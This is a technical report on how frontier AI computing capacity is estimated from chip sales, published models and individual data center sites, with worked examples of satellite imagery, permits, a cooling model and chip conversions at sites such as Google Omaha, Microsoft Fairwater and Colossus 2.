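# Estimating frontier AI compute from data center projects, and comparing its growth with training compute

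## What is being measured, and the three ways to estimate it

AI data centers are groups of buildings full of specialised chips that train and run AI models. Frontier AI developers, the companies behind the most capable models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few others), depend on these sites because the computing capacity they can access limits how large a model they can train and how many people they can serve. Governments also want to know how much capacity there is, so they can plan electricity grids and judge how their countries compare. This report estimates how much capacity the developers have and how fast it is growing.

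Few frontier AI developers disclose how much computing capacity they have. Much of the public research on this comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute founded in 2021. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have disclosed its capacity over time. OpenAI gave the figures in units of electrical power, reporting about 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Outsiders have to estimate the other developers' capacity from indirect evidence, and they need a common set of units to do so.

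### Operations and speed

The smallest unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers using a huge amount of data, and its training compute is the total number of operations this takes. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates the training compute of a recent frontier language model at around 10²⁶ FLOP. Inference means running the trained model to produce answers, and one chatbot response takes roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP. Training such a model therefore takes about as many operations as producing a trillion responses.

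FLOP/s is the number of operations a machine can perform each second. The Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's data sheet lists twice that figure because Nvidia assumes the chip is using sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros in the data. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center hub halves the listed figure because Epoch believes most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers without sparsity.

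The H100 is also used to measure the capacity of other chips. One H100-equivalent (H100e) is the computing capacity of one H100, so a site's capacity in H100e is the combined peak speed of all its AI chips divided by the H100's peak of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. In an example from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e.

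These are theoretical speeds, and chips also differ in memory and in how fast they exchange data, which matters most for inference. According to a November 2026 summary on Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times, so a count in H100e can badly understate gains in inference. The definition of H100e also varies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) divides by the H100's 16-bit speed in its projections and by the 8-bit speed elsewhere.

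### Power

Electrical power is the other common measure, and it is usually easier to estimate from outside a building. IT power is the peak power of the servers and network equipment. Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), leads the sites that Epoch AI tracks, with 1,246 megawatts (MW) of IT power and 1.475 million H100e.

Facility power is the peak power draw of the whole site, including cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is facility power divided by IT power. Across the 99 sites in Epoch AI's hub in December 2026, IT power totals 15.7 GW and facility power totals 20.4 GW, a ratio of 1.3. Where Epoch AI has no better evidence, it assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. Operators more often publish ordinary PUE, which is the same ratio calculated from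 energy used over a period such as a year. It tends to be a little lower than peak PUE because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Google's averaged 1.09 in 2025.

A gigawatt can thus refer to the power of a whole facility, its IT equipment, its servers or only its AI chips. In Epoch AI's breakdown of peak load at a site full of Nvidia GB200 servers, each watt of chip power requires 1.53 watts at the server. Network switches and management machines raise the servers' total by a factor of 1.14, and facility overhead raises it by a further 1.4, for a combined factor of 2.44. Such a site with 1 GW of facility power therefore has about 714 MW of IT power, 627 MW of servers and only 410 MW of AI chips. Treating "10 GW of chips" as equivalent to "10 GW of data centers" gives an error of more than a factor of two.

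Power is also an unreliable measure of computing capacity, because chips differ in how much computing they do per watt. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, has more IT power than OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas (1,037 MW against 824 MW) but less computing capacity (818,000 H100e against 1,019,000).

### Four quantities that go by the same name

The figure a headline gives for a company's "compute" may refer to any of four very different things.

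Announced capacity is what a company has said it will build. It can arrive years later, in stages, or never in full. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives the example of the Goodnight data center in Texas, where the developer, Crusoe, cut its plans from seven buildings to as few as three or four.

Operational capacity is the capacity installed and usable on a given date. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* entry, updated in September 2026, lists 199,000 H100e operating on 237 MW of IT power, and a projected 904,000 H100e on 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028. Quoting the projection as current would overstate the site's computing capacity by a factor of four and a half but its power by only two thirds, because newer chips perform more operations per watt.

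The capacity a developer uses does not correspond to a single site or to the hardware it owns. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Google and Meta own enormous numbers of chips, but their frontier AI laboratories share them with advertising, recommendation systems and, in Google's case, outside customers. Epoch AI estimates from OpenAI's 1.9 GW that the company used about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025 (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million). The central estimate is higher than the capacity of the world's largest single site a year later.

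The operations spent on one training run are not a capacity at all. They are capacity multiplied by time, and by utilization, the share of peak speed that the run achieves in practice:

training compute = H100e × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × utilization × seconds

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on roughly 100,000 H100e. At 40% utilization, the average that Pilz and colleagues assume, such a run would take about 73 days. At the same utilization, the 1.7 million H100e that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could perform as many operations in just over four days.

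No developer devotes its whole fleet to one training run. OpenAI split its 2025 capacity about evenly between inference and R&D, and most research compute goes to experiments and to models that are never released. Ostrovsky shows that final training runs made up less than a quarter of R&D compute spending at OpenAI and at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, each taken separately. A developer's largest known training run is therefore a weak guide to its total capacity.

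### Three routes to an estimate

Researchers can start from the models that developers publish, from the chips that manufacturers sell, or from the sites where the chips stand.

Published models provide the longest record. Epoch AI's database covers more than 3,200 AI models, dating back to 1950, and includes estimates of training compute where the evidence allows. The best evidence is a developer's own account of the hardware and training time. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI infers a language model's training compute from its benchmark scores, assuming that models with similar scores probably used similar amounts of compute. *Data on AI Models* marks the least certain entries as speculative, including some based on leaks or on vague phrases such as "months" of training.

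This is the only one of the three methods that directly estimates the size of a training run. It leaves out inference, failed experiments and unreleased models. It has also become less informative at the frontier. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that data on closed models is limited after early 2025. An undated summary from Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, probably because developers have disclosed little since.

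Estimates based on chip sales cover far more. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-sales database covers six designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon. For Nvidia, the largest, Epoch AI starts with the AI computing revenue that the company reports each quarter. It divides that revenue among chip models using Nvidia's remarks to investors, then divides each portion by an estimated average price to get the number of chips sold.

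The revenue method's estimates can be checked against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, both outside China. The revenue method gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which are about 8% too high and 15% too low. These errors are small for an estimate based on press reports of prices, and one possible cause is that some revenue was assigned to the wrong generation. There is less evidence on other chip designers, especially Amazon, and most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for chip sales span about a factor of two.

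Cumulative chip sales overstate the compute in operation because chips take time to start running after delivery. Epoch AI estimates cumulative sales at around 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if chips take one quarter to go from delivery to operation, and about 12 million if they take two. The delay has such a large effect because the stock is growing fast. Epoch AI also doesn't subtract retired chips, though it expects the effect to be small. A larger limitation is that revenue figures contain no information about where chips are installed or whose models run on them.

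Studying individual sites adds information about where computing capacity is and when it becomes available. Researchers find a data center through news, permits or satellite images, estimate its power from the cooling equipment around it, and convert that power into chips. Because construction is visible and takes months or years, they can also see capacity coming before any chips arrive, which they can't do from sales or published models. But they have to find each site first, and sites under 100 MW easily escape notice. Epoch AI estimates that its hub covers a little under half of the world's AI computing capacity. Amazon's standard buildings are also hard to assess because they have no obvious fans outside to count. The tenant is often secret even when everything else about a site is known.

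The three routes share some inputs, so agreement between two of them is good evidence only where their inputs do not overlap. Epoch AI usually decides which chips are in a given building using its estimates of which company owns which chips. But those ownership estimates are themselves based on site analysis for xAI, and partly for Amazon. Epoch AI tries to avoid this circularity by using only the independent parts of the ownership data.

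### Growth factors and doubling times

Some researchers express growth as a factor per year and others as a doubling time. If a quantity grows by a factor g each year, then

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. For g = 3.3, ln g is 1.194 and ln 2 is 0.693, so the doubling time is 12 × 0.693 / 1.194, or 7.0 months. In the other direction, a doubling time of d months means a yearly factor of 2 raised to the power 12/d; ten months, for instance, gives 2.3.

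| Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 12 months | 8× |
| 2.5× | 9.1 months | 16× |
| 3.3× | 7.0 months | 36× |
| 4× | 6.0 months | 64× |
| 5× | 5.2 months | 125× |

Over three years, a quantity that doubles every seven months grows more than twice as much as one that doubles every nine months.

A growth rate also needs to specify the quantity and period it covers. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard showed the computing capacity of chips sold each quarter growing 2.5 times a year since 2024. Epoch AI also estimates that the total capacity of all available chips has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. The two rates are compatible because the second measures an accumulated stock and includes the surge of 2023, when quarterly additions grew at roughly 6 times a year.

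### How the tracking of sites began

The Top500, which dates from 1993 and ranks machines by how fast they solve linear equations, was for decades the standard public list of large computers. It is a poor guide to AI compute because participation is voluntary, and cloud companies have little reason to interrupt profitable work to run a benchmark. Chinese owners stopped submitting systems in 2022. The test also uses 64-bit numbers, while AI training uses 16-bit or 8-bit ones.

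In April 2025, Pilz and colleagues presented a dataset of 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. They ran automated web searches over successive 12-day windows, used a language model to extract system names and chip counts from the results, and checked the candidates by hand. To qualify, a system had to be on a single campus and have at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. The performance of the leading systems grew by a factor of 2.5 each year. The dataset depended on what owners chose to publish, so its coverage was uneven. It included about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's.

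Satellite images and permits reduced that dependence. Epoch AI opened its Frontier Data Centers Hub in November 2025 with 13 sites, all in the United States, which together held about 2.5 million H100e (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025). By September 2026 the hub had 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page, and by early December it had 99, some of them outside the United States. For paying clients, SemiAnalysis and The Information keep private databases of AI supercomputers, and Omdia tracks chip shipments. The American grid operator MISO reports large new electricity loads, many of them data centers, and the International Energy Agency publishes estimates for data centers as a whole.

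The count of 99 depends on how a site is defined. Epoch AI groups buildings into one site if they have the same hardware owner or operator and are close together, usually less than 10 km apart, even if no network connects them. A "data center" in the hub may therefore be a single hall or a campus spread across a town.

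## Finding a site and estimating its power

Epoch AI finds candidate AI data centers through company announcements, news reports, social media posts, other organisations' databases and its own earlier list of AI supercomputers. That list already included OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene. The data company Aterio reported the Goodnight site in Texas, and the New York Times reported the first of Amazon's sites in Mississippi.

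Public lists of data centers exist too, such as Data Center Map, Baxtel and an atlas from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. The Federation of American Scientists' guide *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns that their completeness and accuracy vary. The lists also mix AI sites with ordinary ones. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) covers 403 large American data centers that were operating between May 2024 and April 2025. *New Research Reveals Electricity Consumption and Carbon Emissions Behind Hyperscale Data Centers* (Brownstein) puts their combined electricity use at 68 to 99 terawatt-hours in a year. Each site therefore drew 19 to 28 MW on average, while the sites in Epoch AI's hub average nearly 160 MW of IT power capacity. General lists thus supply addresses to check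 but do little to identify the large AI sites.

When a source gives only a rough location, Epoch AI searches satellite images of the area. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, it looked for large areas of freshly cleared land in the county. It found one with several long buildings that matched an Amazon data center it had already identified in Indiana. These searches also turn up unexpected sites. While trying to locate part of Meta's Prometheus project in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, Epoch AI found new Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby. If the images don't settle the location, Epoch AI uses AI tools to search for documents such as permits, which often include the exact address.

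The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can find data centers from imagery alone, because the buildings may look too generic and recent high-resolution images cost hundreds to thousands of dollars each. Epoch AI's experience doesn't contradict this, since its searches began with a named county or business park. A site that no journalist, company or official has mentioned could go unnoticed for a long time, even if it appears in satellite images.

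### What counts as one site

Epoch AI counts buildings as one site if they share an owner or operator and are less than about 10 km apart, and this rule affects how large a site appears. Neighbouring Meta, Amazon and Microsoft buildings in New Albany count separately, while one company's buildings can count as a single site even if they are several kilometres apart. A looser distance rule would make the largest sites appear larger even if no chips were added.

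With some exceptions, Epoch AI's hub includes only data centers that started operating in 2024 or later, because older ones are less likely to have been designed for AI. A planned site has to be under construction and have a significant chance of completion. The size threshold is lower outside the United States, so that American sites dominate the hub less.

### What an AI data center looks like from above

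Three features help distinguish a data hall from a warehouse when seen from above, since both are large buildings with flat, pale roofs. The first is cooling units. AI chips produce so much heat that most sites need rows of these units outside the walls or on the roof, where they appear as rectangular boxes with fans on top. The second is backup generators, usually diesel, which form regular rows of smaller boxes along the sides of the building. The third is a substation, which steps down high-voltage power from the grid for the site. In the United States it is usually an open grey slab covered with electrical equipment. Epoch AI looks for the three features in combination, since factories also have substations and many buildings have fans.

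The Federation of American Scientists uses much the same features and adds some ways to tell lookalikes apart. A building with trucks and loading bays around its edges, and little else, is probably a warehouse. Backup generators, unlike cooling units, have no fans on top. Gas turbines that supply a site's main power are larger than backup generators and have round exhaust stacks. The substation may be indoors in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates, and often is in China. A substation beside a data center may also serve a different customer.

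How much an analyst can see in a satellite image depends on its resolution. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite have pixels 10 metres across, small enough to show cleared land and new roofs. The Federation of American Scientists recommends pixels of 50 cm or smaller for identifying equipment. Counting the small fans on an air-cooled chiller, which cools water and blows the heat into the air, requires pixels of 30 cm or smaller.

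Cooling can also distinguish AI buildings from ordinary ones on the same campus. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia where builders cleared land for three zones in October 2023. Only two of them later had enough cooling for AI chips.

Images can also be used to check what companies announce. In April 2025 Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of its Ajman data center were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that part of the foundations was still missing in an image from earlier that month, and judged that the steelwork was still only nearing completion in August. It acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures".

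### What the documents reveal

Air permits are the most useful documents for estimating power. Diesel generators pollute the air, so American data centers normally need a permit for them, and the application gives their number and size. Gas turbines need a permit too. Applications often include blueprints, an address, the facility's owner and the number of buildings planned.

Air permit documents can describe a site's equipment in detail. For Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, the state environment department's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (NDEE, 2025) lists 81 main backup engines and 14 cooling towers. The draft operating permit it covers is for a company named Westwood Solutions LLC, so a search for "Google" could easily miss it. The permit includes cooling towers because water droplets that escape from them carry dissolved solids into the air. The towers account for 5.07 of the 7.49 tons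 of particulate matter that the site may emit each year.

The date and type of a permit also matter. The Omaha site's construction permit, from March 2023, allowed 176 main engines. The later operating permit, which leaves out equipment that is not yet installed, lists 81. Using the construction permit to estimate the site's backup power in 2025 would have more than doubled the estimate. The extra engines are evidence of Google's plans. The construction permit allowed 136 engines of the larger type, exactly four times the 34 at Building 1, which suggests that Google planned four buildings.

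*Westwood Solutions LLC*, a July 2026 public notice from the Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment, describes the regulators' proposal to let the company add 76 main engines and 24 cooling towers. The new towers could remove about 360 MW of heat if they are as large as the existing ones, but the notice doesn't give their size. The company also wouldn't be obliged to build everything it is permitted to.

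Other records fill in parts of the picture that air permits leave out:

- Building permits and blueprints show how many buildings a developer intends and how they are arranged.
- Tax agreements can identify the developer and its plans. Epoch AI used one between Crusoe and local authorities for the Goodnight site.
- Securities filings disclose projects that matter to investors. The sources for infrastructureresearch, in *The Machine That Builds the Machine*, include a filing by the data center company Galaxy, an entry for Galaxy Helios II LLC on the Texas comptroller's list of data centers, and air permit files from the state's environmental regulator. Matching company names across such records can link a little-known subsidiary to its parent.
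- Grid operators' notices give the load they expect to serve. According to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*, the operator MISO was planning for 1,480 MW of Microsoft load at Mount Pleasant in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the site had 369 MW of IT power that July, so a planned load is a poor substitute for evidence of what is running.

Companies sometimes disclose a site's power themselves. Crusoe's 2024 impact report gave the power capacity and number of chips for Abilene, and Elon Musk has posted details of the Colossus sites in Memphis.

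### When generators mislead

Operators often install enough backup generators to carry a site's full peak load, so the generators' total capacity gives a quick estimate of facility power. But Epoch AI finds that backup capacity is sometimes far below peak load, and that this is increasingly common at the largest AI sites.

A site in Port Washington, Wisconsin, may be an example. According to Development Docket's *Port Washington's $15 Billion Vantage Data Center Seeks Air Permits* (2026), which summarises a newspaper report, the application covers 45 diesel generators with a combined capacity of about 87 MW. Epoch AI puts the typical cost of an AI data center at $30 billion per GW of facility power, including the chips, so $15 billion would pay for about 500 MW. If the $15 billion excludes chips and other IT hardware, it would pay for about 1,250 MW of IT power at Epoch AI's figure of $12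 billion per GW. Either way, the generators could carry only a small part of the load, though the developer may apply for more later.

Estimates based on generators can also be too high, because operators install spares. These estimates can be checked against cooling equipment, substations and gas turbine permits. Epoch AI compared six sources in this way for Abilene.

Substations helped indicate how much power was available at the first Colossus site. The Memphis utility had published a satellite image marked with the capacities of two substations, 8 MW and a planned 150 MW. A third looked about as large as the second, so the Federation of American Scientists inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. The utility's own account supported this, as it was already delivering 150 MW and expected to deliver another 150 MW in late 2025. The method needs a nearby substation of known capacity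 for comparison, and a substation's capacity may exceed the load it serves.

### What governments require operators to report

Compulsory reporting could replace much of this work, but existing rules give the public little information about individual sites. European Union rules adopted in 2024 require operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report that power and their energy use to a central database, but the public sees only national and EU-wide totals. In the United States, an executive order of October 2023 called for companies to report the location and total computing power of very large clusters to the federal government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

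State and local disclosure rules vary, as 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* points out, so some construction records never become public. The Omaha air permit is detailed, but Flatwater Free Press' *Data centers can guzzle serious water* reports that Nebraska residents can learn how much power or water a data center uses only if its owner discloses it. A permit lists the equipment that may pollute the air, so an analyst still has to work out the power from that list.

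### The cooling model

In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking computing power, because chip numbers, chip types and power consumption are hard to extract from them. Satellite images can't show the chips inside a finished building, but Epoch AI's cooling model offers a way to estimate the building's power. Almost all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat, so the capacity of the cooling equipment roughly limits how much power the servers can use.

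Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted statistical models that predict a unit's capacity from features visible in an image. The main ones are the type of unit, the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space that the unit takes up. Air-cooled chillers and cooling towers have separate models. The estimate for a whole site then takes two steps:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

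facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from sources other than servers, such as power supplies and lights, which the cooling system also has to remove. The overhead is smaller than peak PUE, which also includes the electricity that runs the cooling system.

SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* gives a rule of thumb that cooling typically takes 60% to 80% of the electricity that does not go to IT equipment, which leaves 20% to 40% for electrical losses, lighting and the like. At a peak PUE of 1.4, a site uses 0.4 watts on overheads for each watt of IT power. Non-cooling uses take 0.08 to 0.16 watts of that, so the cooling overhead is roughly between 1.08 and 1.16. At a peak PUE of 1.2, it is between 1.04 and 1.08.

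Epoch AI replaces its default peak PUEs of 1.2 and 1.4 when it has better evidence. Air cooling, for instance, tends to need a higher value than evaporative cooling. A site with 100 MW of IT power has an estimated facility power of 120 MW at a PUE of 1.2 and 140 MW at 1.4, so choosing the wrong default changes the estimate by about 17%.

The result is the site's power capacity. Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is 60% to 80% of that because of maintenance and idle time.

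### A worked example in Omaha

Epoch AI illustrates the model with a building at Google's Omaha site that has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. It gives the towers' total cooling capacity as 210.5 MW and compares this with a flow of 144,480 gallons of water per minute from a permit document.

Converting that flow into heat takes two steps. By an industry convention, 3 gallons per minute correspond to one cooling-tower ton, a unit equal to 15,000 British thermal units per hour, or 4,396 watts:

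144,480 / 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 × 4,396 watts = 211.7 MW

The model's 210.5 MW is within 1% of this. But the caption's comparison uses the wrong number of towers. NDEE lists the 144,480 gallons per minute as the total for 14 towers in two buildings, with two cells per tower and 5,160 gallons per minute per cell. The seven towers of one building therefore have a nominal capacity of about 106 MW.

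The model's figure of 210.5 MW probably covers both buildings, which would mean the caption is wrong to give it for seven towers. Epoch AI estimates the IT power of the first building at 79 MW and of the two together at 158 MW, so 210.5 MW of cooling for one building would make little sense. If the model did give that figure for seven towers, it was too high by a factor of two.

Dividing the corrected cooling capacity of 105 MW by 79 MW gives a cooling overhead of 1.33, which is higher than expected from the formula. One spare tower in each building would explain the difference, since six towers can remove about 90 MW, which lowers the overhead to 1.14. The overhead may also be higher because a cooling-tower ton includes an allowance for heat from the chillers' compressors as well as heat from the building.

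The generators listed in the permit provide another check. Building 1 has 34 engines that each burn up to 25.5 million British thermal units of fuel per hour and seven that each burn up to 20.6 million. If they turn 35% to 40% of that energy into electricity, which is typical of large diesel generators, their combined output would be 104 to 119 MW. Cleanview, a company that tracks energy and data center projects, lists the building at 87 MW.

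| Evidence for Omaha Building 1 | What it measures | MW |
|---|---|---|
| Water flow in the permit, halved | Heat the towers can remove | 106 |
| Cooling model, halved | Heat the towers can remove | 105 |
| Epoch AI's estimate | IT power | 79 |
| The same, at a peak PUE of 1.2 | Facility power | 95 |
| Cleanview | Capacity, type not stated | 87 |
| Backup engines in the permit | Electrical output | 104–119 |

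These figures are reasonably consistent with a building that has 79 MW of IT power and some spare equipment, but not with one twice as large.

Even the match with the permit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the heat removed depends on how much the towers cool the water as well as on the flow given in the permit. The industry convention assumes a drop of 10 °F (5.6 °C). If the towers cooled the water by 15 °F, the same flow would remove 50% more heat, about 318 MW for the two buildings.

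### How large the errors are

Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's true capacity can be anywhere from half to double what the model predicts, depending on operating conditions such as temperature. The Federation of American Scientists adds that capacity also depends on fan speed, which an image doesn't show.

Epoch AI has found smaller errors in practice. In the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity, it describes its estimates as near-perfect. Where it had some other reference value, such as the IT power implied by a known number of chips, the model gave between 77% and 118% of that value. These results somewhat overstate how accurate the model would be on other sites, because Epoch AI had adjusted it using the reference data after finding larger errors.

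Epoch AI expects its estimate of a site's IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. If the estimate is 100 MW, there is an 80% chance that the true value is between roughly 71 and 140 MW. In January 2026, PurePC's *Satelity zdemaskują ukryte fabryki AI* reported a slightly wider 80% range from Epoch AI, with the true value between 66% and 150% of the estimate. The range can be wider still at an unusual site. The first Colossus data center uses both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, and the Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's estimates for it run from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW.

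Estimates also change as evidence arrives. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records an 8% cut in the estimated power of Huawei's Horinger site, from 184 to 170 MW in November 2026. Stated error ranges assume that the analyst has correctly identified the cooling equipment.

### Mistaken and missing cooling equipment

That assumption failed at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin. Epoch AI first treated the site's large fans as parts of cooling towers, and the model gave an estimate of 1.5 GW. Epoch AI recognised that this was unrealistic for a building of that size. The fans were actually part of air-cooled condensers.

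From above, both types of equipment look like rows of big fans. A cooling tower removes a great deal of heat by evaporating some of its water. At Fairwater, the water stays in a closed loop and the fans blow air over the coils that carry it, so each fan removes much less heat.

The Omaha towers, whose capacity works out at 7.5 MW per fan, suggest roughly how the error arose. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center* reports that Fairwater has 172 fans, each 20 feet (6.1 metres) across. If capacity grows in proportion to the fan's area, a cooling-tower fan of that size would remove about 9.2 MW of heat, and 172 of them would remove 1.6 GW, which is close to Epoch AI's mistaken result. This match is further evidence that the 210.5 MW at Omaha belongs to two buildings, since assigning it to one would double the capacity per fan and give more than 3 GW at Fairwater.

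Epoch AI now estimates the IT power of Fairwater's first building at 369 MW, a quarter of the original result, and does not list the cooling model among the evidence. At a peak PUE of 1.2, that is 443 MW of facility power. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood had linked photographs of the building to a 450 MW Microsoft project at the same location. For the sister site near Atlanta, Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* uses both the cooling model and drone images, and estimates 636 MW of IT power. Drone images can help identify equipment that is ambiguous from directly above.

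An error as large as the one in Wisconsin is fairly easy to catch, because 1.5 GW was implausible for one building. But confusing two types of equipment at a smaller site could produce a believable number that is wrong by a factor of four.

Standard Amazon buildings have no obvious fans outside to count, and Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover them, although such a building can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as operators pack more power into each building. For now, analysts have to rely more on generators, substations, permits and company statements. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that images of the foundations taken before the roof goes on could show how many rows of server racks a hall will hold.

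## Converting power into chips and computing capacity

Once analysts have an estimate of a site's power, they still need to work out how much computing it supports. Epoch AI does this with a chip model that works in both directions. When a company has disclosed its chips, the model gives the power they need:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

Server power per chip includes the chip's share of everything else in the server, such as ordinary processors, memory and networking. The IT overhead, a factor of 1.14, accounts for network and management equipment. Epoch AI based it on expert advice and Nvidia's reference design for the GB200 NVL72, a rack-sized server with 72 AI chips, and applies it to every type of chip. Epoch AI trusts this calculation more than its cooling model, but companies rarely disclose chip counts.

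More often, the analyst knows the power and wants the number of chips:

number of chips = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the maximum power rating of the AI chip alone. Server overhead is the power of the whole server divided by the power of its AI chips. For Nvidia's servers, Epoch AI calculates this ratio from data sheets. For other companies' servers, it combines the two overheads into a single factor of 1.74, the value for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. Google's and Amazon's servers may differ from Nvidia's, but the error is probably modest. If the true factor were 1.6, a site would hold 9% more chips than estimated.

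The last step converts chips into computing capacity:

H100e = number of chips × dense 8-bit operations per second per chip / (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

"Dense" means without sparsity.

Lake Mariner, a site that Epoch AI lists under Anthropic's name, illustrates the calculation. At the end of October 2026, Epoch AI put it at 210 MW of IT power, 125,600 of Google's TPUv7 chips and 293,000 H100e. These figures fit a chip power of about 960 watts:

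210 MW / (960 W × 1.74) ≈ 125,700 chips

125,700 × 2.33 H100e per chip ≈ 293,000 H100e

### Inferring the type of chip

The reverse calculation only works if the analyst knows which chips are in the building. Epoch AI usually relies on its chip ownership estimates and assumes that chips start running one quarter after they are sold. For example, it assumes a mix of TPUv6e and TPUv7 chips for a Google data center operating in the first quarter of 2026, and Nvidia B200s for a Microsoft data center operating by the second quarter of 2025.

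This method identifies the chips a company was typically installing at the time, which may not be the ones in a particular building. An October 2026 revision in Epoch AI's changelog suggests how much the choice of chip matters. Epoch AI tentatively named Meta as the owner of the chips at QTS Cedar Rapids, a planned site in Iowa, reduced the number of Nvidia's forthcoming Rubin chips in its projection, and added 202,000 of the older B300. The site's projected capacity fell by 39%, from 3.67 to 2.25 million H100e, and the changelog records no change in its power.

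A week later Epoch AI revised its estimate for Huawei's campus at Wuhu, in eastern China. It had assumed that the site contained only Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, but switched to a mix of four chips, including 83,600 Nvidia H20s, which Nvidia designed with reduced computing speed to comply with American export rules. The estimated capacity fell by a factor of 1.8, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, while the estimated power fell only from 199 to 197 MW. The change in capacity is larger than the factor of 1.4 within which Epoch AI expects most of its power estimates to fall.

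### Colossus 2 and SpaceX's filing

Colossus 2 is better documented because SpaceX, whose AI division owns it, described the site in its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* quotes the filing's description of the first cluster as having about 110,000 "GB200 processors" and about 210 MW of "compute power", but both phrases are ambiguous.

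A GB200 is a module that combines two B200 AI chips with an ordinary processor, so 110,000 GB200s could mean either 110,000 or 220,000 AI chips. The 210 MW of power is consistent only with 110,000. It would supply 220,000 chips with 955 watts each, less than the 1,200 watts that Nvidia allows for a B200 in this server. 110,000 chips would get 1,909 watts each, which leaves a plausible amount for the rest of the server. Epoch AI finds that people in the industry usually count individual B200s, so "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" means 50,000 B200s. Read literally, the phrase could also mean 50,000 modules with 100,000 chips, or 50,000 racks with 3.6 million.

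"Compute power" could refer to the chips, the servers or all the IT equipment. At 1,200 watts each, 110,000 chips need 132 MW. Their servers need about 202 MW, and all the IT equipment needs about 230 MW. SpaceX's 210 MW is closest to the figure for servers, which is how Epoch AI interprets it, although the calculation doesn't rule out IT power. The conversion is then:

IT power = 210 MW × 1.14 = 239 MW

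computing capacity = 110,000 × 5.0 × 10¹⁵ / (1.979 × 10¹⁵) = 278,000 H100e

If SpaceX meant IT power instead, the estimate of 239 MW would be 14% too high, but the computing capacity would stay the same because it depends only on the chip count. Satellite images somewhat support these figures. In September 2025 they showed 121 air-cooled chillers, enough for about 200 MW, and by October the gas turbines that power the site looked connected.

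Epoch AI used the same filing to estimate the next two stages:

| Date of stage | AI chips added | Server power added | Total IT power | Total capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 110,000 | 210 MW | 239 MW | 278,000 H100e |
| April 2026 | 110,000 | 220 MW | 490 MW | 556,000 H100e |
| June 2026 | at least 220,000 | over 400 MW | 946 MW | 1,112,000 H100e |
| February 2027 (projected) | not disclosed | not disclosed | 1,531 MW | 1,824,000 H100e |

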